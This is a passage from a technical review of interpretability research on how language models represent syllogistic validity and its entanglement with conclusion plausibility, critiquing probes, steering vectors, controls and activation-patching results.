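The wording of a syllogism determines whether it is valid, so a powerful enough classifier could work out validity from a faithful record of the text. A linear probe is not powerful, but it may still be able to do this when there are only about two dozen forms.

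A model's activations could have a separate direction for each argument form without anything in the model marking which forms are valid. Training would then give the probe a positive weight for each valid form and a negative weight for each invalid one. The probe would sort new arguments perfectly as long as their forms appeared in training. The activations would distinguish patterns of words, but the information about which patterns are valid would come from the researcher's labels.

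Valentino and colleagues list 27 premise pairs that recur throughout their data. Maraia and colleagues do not describe keeping any of their 24 schemes out of the training set. They reworded some test arguments, changing "All celestial bodies are stars" to "Every single celestial body is a star", and Qwen-2.5-7B, with edits chosen by the probe, still scored 88.7%, down from 97.3%. But rewording does not change an argument's form, so the probe could still have been matching new arguments to forms from the training set.

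A probe may need even less than a list of forms. Nothing follows from two negative premises, or from two premises that both begin with "some". These two rules exclude 28 of the 64 premise pairs, and 27 of the remaining 36 have a valid conclusion. The data of Bertolazzi and colleagues, on which Maraia and colleagues partly based theirs, look especially vulnerable to this shortcut. The published accuracies imply that the test portion has 162 valid and 222 invalid arguments, which is exactly the ratio of 27 to 37. The 27 pairs therefore seem to appear only with valid conclusions, and the other 37 only with invalid ones. If so, a classifier could get 55 of the 64 pairs right, or 86%, using only the words "all", "no", "some" and "not" in the premises, without the conclusion or the order of the terms. Evans and colleagues blocked this shortcut in 1983 by using each pair of premises in both a valid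 and an invalid argument.

Subtracting a confounding property from the activations is the usual remedy, but it cannot work here. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had the same problem when studying a different question in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took deductive, inductive and abductive problems from three benchmarks, one for each kind of reasoning, and a probe on Qwen3-14B distinguished them with 100% accuracy. When they removed whatever a linear model could predict from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance for three classes. They concluded that the probe had detected only the format of the task.

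That conclusion is too strong. Each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the benchmark also removed the kind of reasoning, and accuracy would have fallen to roughly chance whatever the probe had detected. The experiment does show that such a design cannot separate the two explanations. Subtracting argument form to isolate validity would have the same problem, since form determines validity.

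### Four controls

The most informative control is to train the probe on some forms and test it on others. A probe that had only memorized which forms are valid would do no better than chance on new ones. The new forms should include some that share their quantifiers but differ in validity. For example, "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" is valid, but "All A are B, all C are B, so all A are C" is not.

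Another control uses shuffled labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that scrambles the training labels and leaves the activations and the test labels alone. If accuracy drops to chance, the real labels must correspond to something in the activations, though that could still be form. A stricter version would give each form a random label and use it in both training and testing. A probe that could memorise any list of forms would then do as well with the random labels as with the correct ones. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the random one, called selectivity, is better evidence than accuracy alone. Hewitt and Liang introduced this idea in 2019. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) used random labels in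 this way when probing BERT, an older language model, for entailment between sentences.

Researchers can also train a classifier on the input words and see how much the model's activations add. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* does this with sequences of three to five characters. Classifiers that use only the input can perform well. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), probes given only the vectors for the names in a prompt, before any layer had processed them, predicted which of two conflicting beliefs would dominate at least as well as the model did.

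The last control is to score the probe only on conflict items, where a probe that read plausibility would get everything wrong. If the four cells were equal in size, the published accuracies would already rule out such a probe, because even Llama-3.1-8B's 91.7% would require at least 83% on conflict items. A result from Gemma-2-9B suggests that the cells may not be equal. The edited model answered correctly every time the probe was right, so its accuracy should have been at least the probe's 97.4%, but it was 89.6%. Maraia and colleagues average a model's accuracy over the four cells. If their figure for the probe instead counts every argument equally, the probe's few errors could be concentrated in one small cell. Separate probe accuracies for the four cells would show whether they are.

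Neither syllogism study reports any of these controls. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) blocks one shortcut in its dataset of 10,720 arguments, which all start from a rule "if A, then B". B is negative equally often in valid and invalid arguments, so a probe that used only that feature would score 50%. But the arguments take only eight forms, so a probe could still memorize which ones are valid unless some were left out of its training data.

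### A test on unseen logical structures

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran most of the missing controls, though not on syllogisms. They took their material from *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025), which repeats the same chains of logical steps in different topics and languages to separate logic from wording. They used 30 of these chains, each in 20 topics, and paired every true conclusion with a false one that differed by a single edit. This gave 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion follows.

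The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" to all 1,200 items. Villuri and colleagues then trained a probe on 29 structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for every structure. The probe was right 89.8% of the time. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random valid item above a random invalid one, was 0.96 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was at least 0.90 on each of the 30 structures, so memorising structures cannot explain the result.

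They also varied what the classifier could see:

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations for the full argument | 0.96 |
| Activations, with premises from another argument | 0.83 |
| Activations, with no premises | 0.82 |
| Overlap of words between premises and conclusion | 0.76 |
| Output of a separate text-encoding model | 0.64 |

Predicting validity from the words alone works clearly worse than predicting it from the model's activations. But the middle rows cast some doubt on whether the probes read validity, because a probe without the right premises got most of the way to the score of a probe that had them. Most of the false candidates reverse the true conclusion, and a reversed sentence often looks odd by itself. On candidates generated by a rule that negates the conclusion, the probe reached 0.93 without any premises.

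Better evidence comes from false candidates that use the same words in different roles, for example by swapping "module" and "application" in a sentence about which one builds and which one has passed its tests. On one such group, the probe's AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so it must have been using the relation between premises and conclusion, though the group contained only 46 false candidates.

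A reversed conclusion contradicts the premises, which is more than failing to follow from them. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes the two by asking separately whether each syllogism is valid and whether its premises and conclusion can all be true together. In the earlier argument about roses, the conclusion can be true alongside the premises but does not have to be. A probe that detected only contradictions would do well on most of Villuri and colleagues' items but would misclassify the rose argument.

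Another result bears on whether a linear probe could be doing the reasoning itself. Villuri and colleagues described an ant moving around a grid and asked the model to check a claim about where it ended up. The text determines the answer, as it does for a syllogism, but the probe's AUC was only 0.58 for paths of four to six moves. It was 0.70 for paths of two or three moves, which the small model could partly follow. So the probe apparently cannot add up a few moves by itself, and its success on the logical problems probably depends partly on the model's computation. This doesn't rule out the concern for the syllogism probes, however, because recognising one of 24 familiar forms is much easier than tracking an ant.

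### How much of the gap is a misplaced threshold?

Before a model outputs "yes" or "no", it computes a score for each word. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the "no" score from the "yes" score and found that this margin was usually higher for valid items than for invalid ones (AUC 0.89). Qwen3-0.6B still output "yes" every time because the margin was always positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would change. Choosing a new threshold from the other structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the activations. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect.

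Response bias therefore explained most of the gap between the probe and the answers in this model. In the larger Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the margin's AUC was 0.98 and the probe's was 0.99, so the probe added very little. It still gave the correct verdict on 63% of the 82 questions that Qwen3-4B got wrong.

This makes the comparison in the syllogism study less impressive. The probe learned its threshold from labelled examples, while the model answered with the threshold it already had. A fairer test would fit a threshold to the model's own scores for "valid" and "invalid" before comparing the model with the probe. Maraia and colleagues do not report this test, so we don't know how much of Llama-3.1-8B's 33-point gap would remain.

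Some of the probe's advantage might well remain even with the best threshold on the model's answer, because a single threshold cannot remove a content effect. In the two-number toy model from the introduction, no threshold on the number that decides the answer gets more than three of the four arguments right, but the probe gets all four by using the other number to correct for plausibility. Villuri and colleagues did not test every combination of validity and plausibility, so their result does not show whether real models resemble the toy model in this respect.

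### Probes for truth

Researchers have examined probes for truth more thoroughly than probes for validity. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for calling what a truth probe finds a belief. The representation should be accurate, coherent and uniform across topics, and the model should use it to produce its output. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026), Mendozza and Søgaard applied these criteria to probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. In large models, the probes were accurate, and pushing activations along their directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. The directions were consistent across topics when the training data were diverse.

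By these standards, the published accuracies of the syllogism probes address only the first criterion. To show uniformity, the probes would have to succeed on new argument forms. High accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. The larger the gap between the probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's answers, the less the model can be relying on that information.

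Truth probes also react to the text before a statement. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed premises before answers to school science questions. A Llama2-7b probe trained on answers without premises gave new answers an average probability of truth of 0.50 when they had no premises, 0.78 when the premises supported them and 0.24 when the premises contradicted them. A probe trained with premises present gave 0.92 for supported answers and 0.10 for contradicted ones. A truth probe thus partly registers whether a statement follows from the preceding text, which is close to what a validity probe is supposed to detect.

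Some of this sensitivity is unrelated to logic. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with unrelated sentences or random characters, neither of which should affect whether an answer is true. These replacements moved the reading of the probe trained without premises about as far as the real premises did, and moved the other probe's reading a little more than half as far. On a second dataset, one probe reached 63% accuracy without any sensitivity to the premises, because the wording of the statements revealed some of the answers. A validity probe could have either weakness, and a simple way to check is to swap in the wrong premises, as Villuri and colleagues did.

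Schouten and colleagues also asked whether a model treats a stated premise as true, which judging validity requires, or relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. They compared two versions of OLMo-7B and found that the one trained to follow instructions was more inclined to treat the text's claims as true, at least in its later layers.

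## The shared direction for "valid" and "true"

A probe shows that a model's activations distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones, but not how the model uses the distinction. Bertolazzi and colleagues started from the model's verdicts instead. They found the direction in which activations move as the answer changes from "invalid" to "valid", and compared it with the matching direction from "false" to "true". The two directions are fairly close, and pushing activations along either one can change both kinds of verdict. The researchers conclude that models conflate validity with plausibility, and that this causes the content effect.

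### Two tasks and two vectors

Each of the ten Qwen and Gemma models did two tasks using the same 1,280 syllogisms as in the accuracy results given earlier. In the validity task, the model read a whole syllogism and replied "valid" or "invalid". In the plausibility task, it read only a conclusion from the set, such as "All evergreens are pines", and replied "true" or "false" to say whether the statement holds in the real world. The two prompts are otherwise worded almost identically.

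For each task and layer, Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the last-token activations by the model's own answers and computed the difference in means between the groups. The resulting validity vector points from "invalid" to "valid", and the plausibility vector from "false" to "true". They then measured each vector's steering power, the share of answers that flip when the vector is added to steer against them. They left the vectors unscaled to test their size as well as their direction. Both vectors have a steering power close to 0 in early layers and close to 1 in late ones.

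High steering power is easy to get near the output. Suppose that at the last layer the model's score for "valid" is on average 3 points higher than its score for "invalid" when it answers "valid", and 3 points lower when it answers "invalid". Adding the validity vector then raises the difference by about 6 points, which flips all but the most extreme "invalid" answers. This would happen whatever the two groups of arguments had in common, because the model's own answers define the groups. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of steering vectors for reasoning, similarly describes a vector added at the last layer as just raising the scores of the tokens it points toward, since no later layer processes it. High steering power several layers earlier is more informative, because the later layers could have kept the change from affecting the answer.

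### How close the two vectors are

Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the vectors only at layers where steering power exceeded 0.75. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two models they examine most closely, the average cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (an angle of roughly 50 to 61 degrees), depending on the model and the prompt. In a three-dimensional projection of Qwen2.5-32B's activations at layer 50 of 64, the four kinds of answer form four clusters, and the step from "false" to "true" runs roughly parallel to the step from "invalid" to "valid".

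In one control task, the model classified a word from the syllogisms as a hypernym of another (a broader category, as "trees" is of "pines") or a hyponym (a narrower one). In a second, it classified requests as harmful or harmless. The validity vector had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to 0.13 with one task's vector and −0.12 to −0.17 with the other's, so neither the shared vocabulary nor the two-answer format is enough to produce the alignment between validity and plausibility.

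Other research also suggests that a cosine similarity of 0.5 or 0.6 is high. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed mean-difference vectors between right and wrong answers on three question sets, covering school science, high-school biology and common misconceptions. Every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.15 in two small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, although a third, Gemma-2-2B, showed partial alignment. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a similar result with trained probes. It seems odd that "valid" and "true" are closer together than "correct about biology" and "correct about misconceptions", but a difference in procedure may explain it. Armstrong and colleagues showed their models a question with an answer and didn't ask for a verdict, whereas the Qwen and Gemma models used to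 compare "valid" and "true" were about to give one.

A model can still distinguish the two properties when their alignment is 0.6. In the two-number toy model from the introduction, the validity vector is (2, 0) and the plausibility vector is (3, 4), which also have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Yet a probe with weights 4 and −3 reads validity perfectly. Moving an activation along (3, 4) changes the probe's total by 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0, so plausibility has no effect on it. The average difference between valid and invalid arguments can therefore lean toward plausibility even when the best direction for reading validity does not.

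Real models show this separation too. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous series of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment. Each series ran from the plain mean difference to a direction corrected for how widely activations vary within each group, which usually classifies better. They compared the directions at equal strength, measured by how much each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best lay at least as close to the mean difference as those that classified best. The mean-difference vectors of Bertolazzi and colleagues are therefore a reasonable choice for steering, but their alignment is weak evidence about whether a probe could separate validity from plausibility. The alignment is consistent with both possibilities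 that the introduction left open, that models represent validity separately without using it and that they never separate it.

### Using one vector to overturn the other verdict

If the two vectors share a component that affects the answer, each should change answers on the other's task. Bertolazzi and colleagues added or subtracted the plausibility vector while the models judged validity, and the validity vector while the models judged single statements, again choosing the sign that opposed the original answer. Both vectors changed answers on the other task in some late layers. In nine of the ten models, steering power exceeded 0.75 in at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B, it reached about 0.5. Transfer worked in fewer layers in Qwen3-14B than in Qwen2.5-32B, which has the larger content effect.

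Adding a plausibility vector made from sentences like "All evergreens are pines", which contain no premises and don't mention validity, can change the model's answer from "invalid" to "valid". This shows that the shared component can affect the answer, which the cosine similarity alone does not show.

The steering experiment doesn't establish that the content effect arises this way. Researchers pushed the activation by the full distance between an average "false" and an average "true". When the model processes an ordinary syllogism with a believable conclusion, its activation may move much less along this direction, or not at all. A more direct test would measure how far apart plausible and implausible arguments of the same form lie along the shared direction, remove that difference, and check whether the content effect disappears. The cross-steering results also cover only validity and plausibility,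 so it is hard to know how unusual the transfer is without knowing how strongly the harmlessness and hypernymy vectors steer the validity task. A long enough vector may flip many answers even if it is only slightly aligned with the validity vector.

### Does alignment predict the content effect?

If the shared direction causes the bias, models with more closely aligned vectors should be more biased. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this on ten models, each with three wordings of a prompt that asked for an immediate answer and three wordings of a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. That makes 60 combinations, of which they dropped three because small models answered directly despite being told to reason. The regression on the remaining 57 gave

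content effect = −0.260 + 0.188 × direct + 0.557 × cosine similarity,

where "direct" is 1 for an immediate answer and 0 for step-by-step reasoning. Each model also had its own adjustment to the constant. The coefficient of 0.557 has a p-value of 0.017 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.100 to 1.014, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight relationship to a very strong one.

By this equation, raising the cosine similarity from 0.48 to 0.64, the range seen in the main models, would raise the content effect by 0.09. Switching from step-by-step reasoning to an immediate answer raises it by 0.19, so alignment is the weaker predictor over this range.

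The 57 points are also not fully independent. Three wordings of one prompt to one model are nearly repeats, and the ten models belong to only three families. The adjustment for each model corrects for some of this. But to the extent that alignment varies between models rather than between wordings, the coefficient is based on about ten cases, and a p-value of 0.017 leaves little margin for error.

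Another difficulty is that a validity vector built from a biased model's verdicts can pick up some of the bias, as the toy model showed. This can happen even if the model represents validity and plausibility along perpendicular directions. We can use the published accuracies to calculate how unevenly the plausible test arguments fall into the "valid" and "invalid" groups.

| Model | Content effect | Plausible share of arguments called "valid" | Plausible share of arguments called "invalid" |
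|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 75% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 67% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 51% | 51% |

More biased models have more plausibility mixed into their validity vectors, so some correlation between alignment and the content effect could appear even if alignment didn't cause the effect. The size of that correlation depends on whether models represent the plausibility of an argument's conclusion in the same direction as the truth of a single statement, which nobody has measured here. Researchers could keep plausibility out of the validity vector by using the correct labels and subtracting the activations for invalid arguments from those for valid ones, separately for plausible and implausible conclusions, then averaging the two differences.

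Uneven groups cannot explain most of the alignment, however. When Qwen2.5-32B reasons step by step, it makes few mistakes, and the shares of plausible conclusions in its two groups differ by about three percentage points instead of thirty. If uneven groups were the main source of the alignment, step-by-step reasoning should reduce it sharply, but Bertolazzi and colleagues found no significant difference in alignment between the two kinds of prompt across their models (p = 0.625).

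That result also fits poorly with their own account. The content effect is much smaller with step-by-step reasoning, but the two vectors are about as closely aligned as before, so what they share is evidently not enough by itself to bias the verdict. Bertolazzi and colleagues note this and suggest studying how the representations develop over the whole chain of reasoning, since they measured only the last token before the answer.

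### A general "yes"

Calling an argument "valid" and calling a statement "true" both express approval. The two vectors may therefore share a component that means something like "yes" or "this is right", which the model computes after judging the argument or statement. Their alignment would then reflect how the model expresses its verdict, and would not be evidence of whether believability influenced the judgement.

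The step-by-step results favour this reading. By the time the model is about to write its final answer, it has usually reached a conclusion in its reasoning and only has to state it. The vectors are still aligned at that point, although believability hardly influences the answer. An approval component would be present in both conditions, because the model has to give a verdict in both.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports one such component in a trained vector that makes a model report more accurately on its own internal states. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts a vector into scores for output words, and found a general affirmation direction associated with "YES". It was prominent in the middle layers, so measuring before the last few layers would not necessarily have let Bertolazzi and colleagues avoid an approval component.

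Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, provide evidence that asking a model for a verdict changes the truth direction a probe finds. They gave Llama-3.1-8B statements about cities and arithmetic, either alone or after a question such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions from the two conditions were almost at right angles. Directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned. Asking about correctness also made the directions more general. A probe trained on sums with two operations did poorly on facts about cities when the model read the statements alone, but reached an AUC of 0.96 when a question came first.

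A general "yes" would produce that pattern. Alternatively, the question may lead the model to judge whether the statement is true, in a form common to geography and arithmetic, before it chooses an answer. The shared component would then be part of that judgement. The experiments of Poulis and colleagues don't distinguish between these explanations.

The controls used by Bertolazzi and colleagues don't settle the question either, because their answers are poor substitutes for "yes". A model that labels "trees" a hypernym of "pines" isn't expressing approval. The label "harmless" is closer to approval, but it describes a request rather than expressing agreement with a claim. A better control would have the model answer "true" or "false" about something unrelated to belief or logic, such as whether a sentence has more than six words. If the validity vector aligned with the vector from this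 control as closely as with the plausibility vector, the shared component would be approval.

An even simpler test would be to reverse the question and ask "Is this argument faulty?", so that "yes" goes with invalid arguments. If researchers again subtract the average for arguments judged invalid from the average for those judged valid, a component for approval should change sign, while a component for logical merit should stay the same. Researchers could also avoid approving words altogether by assigning labels such as "A" and "B" at random to the two verdicts.

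The datasets in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) could be used to compare the validity vector with vectors for different kinds of truth. They contain about 1,200 true and false statements for each kind, including empirical truth ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical truth and fictional truth ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). Plausibility, as these studies define it, concerns the real world. If the validity vector were as close to a vector for fictional truth as to one for empirical truth, agreement with the real world would not explain its similarity to the plausibility vector.

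### The task-difference vector

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. For this they made a vector that ignores the model's answers entirely. At each layer they averaged the activations for all the prompts in the validity task and subtracted the average for all the prompts in the plausibility task:

task-difference vector = mean activation in the validity task − mean activation in the plausibility task

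The vector is meant to point toward what is specific to judging arguments and away from what is specific to judging whether a statement is true. They added it to the activation for every argument, always with the same sign. At its original length, it did not reduce the bias enough, so they tried multiplying it by 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 on Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, settled on 1.5, and used that value for the other eight models.

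They chose the layer separately for each model, looking for one where the content effect fell and accuracy either rose or dropped by no more than 5%. They chose layer 43 in Qwen2.5-32B and layer 26 in Qwen3-14B, and don't mention using a separate set of arguments to make these choices. With 64 layers and five multipliers, Qwen2.5-32B alone has 320 possible settings, and the best of so many will look somewhat better than it would on new arguments.

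Accuracy on belief-consistent and conflict items can be calculated from the published overall accuracy and content effect. It is the overall accuracy plus half the content effect for belief-consistent items, and minus half the content effect for conflict items.

| Model | Accuracy | Content effect | Belief-consistent items | Conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, unedited | 81.6 | 0.348 | 99.0 | 64.2 |
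| Qwen2.5-32B, edited | 82.2 | 0.072 | 85.8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, unedited | 86.5 | 0.213 | 97.2 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, edited, as reported | 96.7 | 0.043 | 98.9 | 94.6 |

In Qwen2.5-32B, the edit cut the content effect by four fifths but lowered the overall error rate only from 18.4% to 17.8%. The model got about 14 more conflict items right in every hundred, but about 13 more belief-consistent items wrong. The edit would barely help someone who needed correct verdicts, though it might still be useful where errors that favour believable conclusions do more harm than other errors.

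The unedited model distinguished valid from invalid arguments with a d′ of about 2.9 for plausible conclusions and 2.3 for implausible ones. By a rough estimate from signal detection theory, accuracy would have been about 90% if the edit had preserved this ability and placed the threshold halfway between valid and invalid arguments in each group. The edited model's accuracy was 82%, so the edit either left the thresholds in poor positions or made the model worse at telling the arguments apart. Accuracy for each of the four combinations of validity and plausibility would help show which, but the published results for the edited model include only overall accuracy and the content effect.

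The reported improvement in Qwen3-14B is much larger, with errors falling from 13.5% to 3.3%, but it may reflect a copying mistake. The edited model's accuracy of 96.70% is identical to the figure in the paper's main results table for the unedited model reasoning step by step. The four cell accuracies in that table (95.31, 99.10, 92.50 and 99.90) average 96.70, so the number is correct there. If one of the two figures is a mistake, it is probably the one for the edited model.

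The step-by-step results also have problems. The appendix gives 98.47% for what seems to be the same test. The content effect in the main table is 0.014, but the accuracies printed above it give 0.018. A score of 99.90% cannot come from a single run over the 102 arguments in that cell, because one error would lower it to 99.02%. None of this proves that the result for the edited model is wrong, and two runs can have the same accuracy by coincidence. The researchers have released their code and data, so anyone with a suitable computer can check. Until someone does, Qwen3-14B is weak support for the claim that the method improves reasoning accuracy. Bertolazzi and colleagues repeat that claim in the abstract of the version they published in July 2026. The graphs for the other models show accuracy and bias improving together in many cases, though the same choice of layers affects them.

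Bertolazzi and colleagues regard the reduced bias as further evidence for their account, since they designed the edit to separate validity from plausibility. But adding one vector to every activation cannot separate anything at the layer where it is added. If a plausible argument has the activation h₁ and an implausible one h₂, then

(h₁ + c) − (h₂ + c) = h₁ − h₂,

so the two remain exactly as far apart, and in the same direction, whatever vector c is. The validity and plausibility vectors at that layer keep the same cosine similarity too, as long as the groups stay the same. Any effect on the bias has to come from the way later layers respond to activations in the new position.

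It is also unclear what the vector contains. The two tasks differ in whether the prompt has premises, in its length, and in whether the possible answers are "valid" and "invalid" or "true" and "false", and the vector includes all of these differences. It may work by strengthening the instruction to judge the argument, much as repeating the instruction in the prompt might. If subtracting the average for the hypernym task instead of the plausibility task reduced the content effect just as much, then moving away from plausibility would not be why the edit works. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all.

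### Where the association might come from

Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute the shared direction to the training text. Their conjecture, mentioned in the introduction, is that most valid arguments in the text also have true premises. This explains one half of the content effect better than the other. It would explain why models reject valid arguments with implausible conclusions, since such arguments would be rare in the text. Explaining why models accept invalid arguments with plausible conclusions requires a further assumption, which seems likely, that people seldom point out bad reasoning when they agree with the conclusion.

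The association between "valid" and "true" could instead come from ordinary English. People say "that's a valid point" about a claim they agree with, and few of them mean that it follows from stated premises. A model could learn the association from such phrases without seeing any arguments. Researchers could test this by asking "Does the conclusion have to be true if the premises are?" rather than whether the argument is valid. The new wording should weaken both the alignment and the content effect if the association comes from the word "valid", but should matter much less if it comes from the arguments in the training text.

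Researchers could start with a model whose training text is public and estimate how often valid arguments in that text have false conclusions. A low rate would show only that the conjecture is possible. To test it properly, they could train several small models on text that differs only in how often valid arguments have false conclusions, say 1%, 10% and 50% of the time. If the conjecture is right, the content effect will shrink as that share rises. The validity and plausibility vectors should also become less aligned if the shared direction causes the bias. If that direction is mostly a general "yes", they should stay aligned even in a model that has lost its bias.

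## Where in the forward pass believability affects the verdict

When a model rejects a valid argument because its conclusion is false, the falsehood must have changed a number that the verdict depends on somewhere in the forward pass, the single run of computation from the prompt to the next token. Finding where this happens would show where an edit could prevent the error, and whether the model had already worked out the argument's validity by then. Several teams have measured activations layer by layer, and in many of their results validity is easiest to read or change in the layers a little past the middle. Believability may take effect in different layers.

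### What the layer profiles measure

The table combines Valentino and colleagues' probes, Bertolazzi and colleagues' steering experiments, and Maraia and colleagues' comparison of abstract arguments.

| Measurement | Where it is strongest |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of probes for validity and for plausibility | Third quarter of the layers |
| Steering power of the validity and plausibility vectors | Near 0 in early layers, near 1 in late ones |
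| Reduction of the content effect by the task-difference vector | Layer 43 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B, layer 26 of 40 in Qwen3-14B |
| Separation of valid from invalid abstract arguments | Layers 13–17 of 32 in Mistral-7B, 24–29 of 40 in Qwen3-14B, 18–22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B |

The agreement is closest in Qwen3-14B, where the best layer for reducing the content effect falls inside the range of layers that best separates abstract arguments. Some of the agreement comes from the design, though. Valentino and colleagues steered only in the third quarter of the layers because their probes performed best there, so their success doesn't show that steering other layers would have worked less well.

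Bertolazzi and colleagues also plotted Qwen2.5-32B's activations in three dimensions at 14 layers between the first and the last. The groups of answers separated only in the later layers. Even in these layers, many arguments stayed close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" when the model had to answer immediately, but they formed tight, distant clusters after step-by-step reasoning. This is compatible with probes succeeding at earlier layers, because the plots show only the directions in which activations vary most, and a probe can find a small, consistent difference that the plots don't show.

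The measurement on abstract arguments has a different limitation, which is that these arguments contain letters instead of words, so there is nothing in them to believe or disbelieve. For each ordinary argument, Maraia and colleagues took an abstract argument of the same validity and a similar one of the opposite validity. They computed the cosine similarity between their activations and looked for the layers where the average similarity was lowest.

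A low cosine similarity may reflect a small shared component in the activations rather than an especially clear representation of validity. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are as far apart as (2, 1) and (2, −1), but the first pair has a cosine similarity of 0.98 and the second has one of 0.6, only because the component the vectors share is 2 instead of 10. Subtracting the average activation at each layer before comparing would remove this problem.

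The steering and abstract-argument measurements come from the last token of the prompt. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' prompts, a question about validity follows the conclusion, so the activation at the last token contains no information about the argument until attention moves it there. The model may represent the conclusion as false many layers earlier, at the conclusion's tokens. So a steering power of zero at the last token in layer 5 is not evidence that layer 5 is irrelevant to the bias.

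### How the three locations can differ

A made-up four-layer model shows how far apart these locations can be. Let v be 1 for a valid argument and −1 for an invalid one, and let p be 1 for a plausible conclusion and −1 for an implausible one.

- Layer 1 writes p at the last word of the conclusion.
- Layer 2 works out validity at the same word but mixes in belief, and stores v + 2p.
- Layer 3 subtracts 2p from the stored number and copies the result, v, to the last token of the prompt.
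- Layer 4 replaces the number at the last token with the stored v + 2p. The model answers "valid" if this is above 0.

The last token then goes through these values:

| Argument | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 0 | 1 | 3 | valid |
| Valid, implausible | 0 | 1 | −1 | invalid |
| Invalid, plausible | 0 | −1 | 1 | valid |
| Invalid, implausible | 0 | −1 | −3 | invalid |

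A probe at the last token classifies all four arguments correctly by validity after layer 3, but after layer 4 no cut-off classifies more than three correctly. Steering after layer 3 with any vector leaves every answer unchanged, because layer 4 replaces whatever is there. After layer 4, the average is 2 for arguments called "valid" and −2 for those called "invalid". The steering vector is the difference, 4, and it flips all four answers.

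Believability distorts the verdict in layer 2, at a different token. In the valid, implausible argument, changing p from −1 to 1 at the conclusion's last word corrects the answer only if the change comes before layer 2. The stored number then becomes 3 instead of −1, and the model answers "valid". After layer 2, the stored number is already −1, so the answer stays "invalid".

Someone who measured only the last token would wrongly conclude that the model computes validity in layer 3 and that believability then overrides it in layer 4.

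### Patching a circuit for syllogisms

Finding where believability affects the verdict requires changing one part of the computation and recording what happens to the answer. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They worked mainly on GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019 with 24 layers.

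The researchers had the model complete a syllogism instead of judging one. The prompt was "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and they subtracted the model's score for B from its score for C, so a positive difference meant success. They then changed the second B to a new letter. This broke the link between the premises, so C no longer followed and B became the right completion. They reran the changed prompt many times, each time replacing one activation with its value from the original run. If the preference for C returned, that activation carried information about the link.

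The search pointed to particular attention heads. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel and differ in which earlier tokens they read and what they copy from them. Some heads continue the pattern of the first premise ("all A are B"), which raises the score of the wrong answer, B. One head in layer 11 reads the repeated middle term B and writes a vector that lowers B's score. Other heads, called mover heads, carry information about the terms to the last token. Mover heads that raise B's score begin to act around layer 10, and those that raise C's score begin around layer 14, after which the prediction shifts from B to C.

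With letters, this set of heads, or circuit, was both necessary and sufficient. Disabling its heads lowered the score difference, and keeping them while disabling all other heads restored the model's original performance. (To disable a head, the researchers replaced its output with an average.)

Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. One set of arguments had true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal," and the other had false ones, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." The circuit was still necessary for both. By itself, it recovered much of the performance on true premises but did not restore performance on false ones. They suggest that heads outside the circuit carry beliefs that interfere with the inference.

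With the outside heads disabled, performance stayed below that of the full model, so at least some of those heads must help the model reach the correct answer. This doesn't quite support the reading that they only pull the answer away from "blond", because disabling them should then have helped. Interference could instead come from the MLPs, which kept running throughout, or from heads in the circuit that behave differently when they process words.

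Another experiment is better evidence that meaning interferes. In this form of argument, the identity of A should not affect the choice between B and C. Kim and colleagues changed only A and recorded how much the score difference fell. The average fall was 0.00 with letters and 0.66 with words. They report the fall with words as a 300% change from the baseline, so the average difference must have started near 0.22 and ended near −0.44. This means the model went from favouring the correct word to favouring the middle term.

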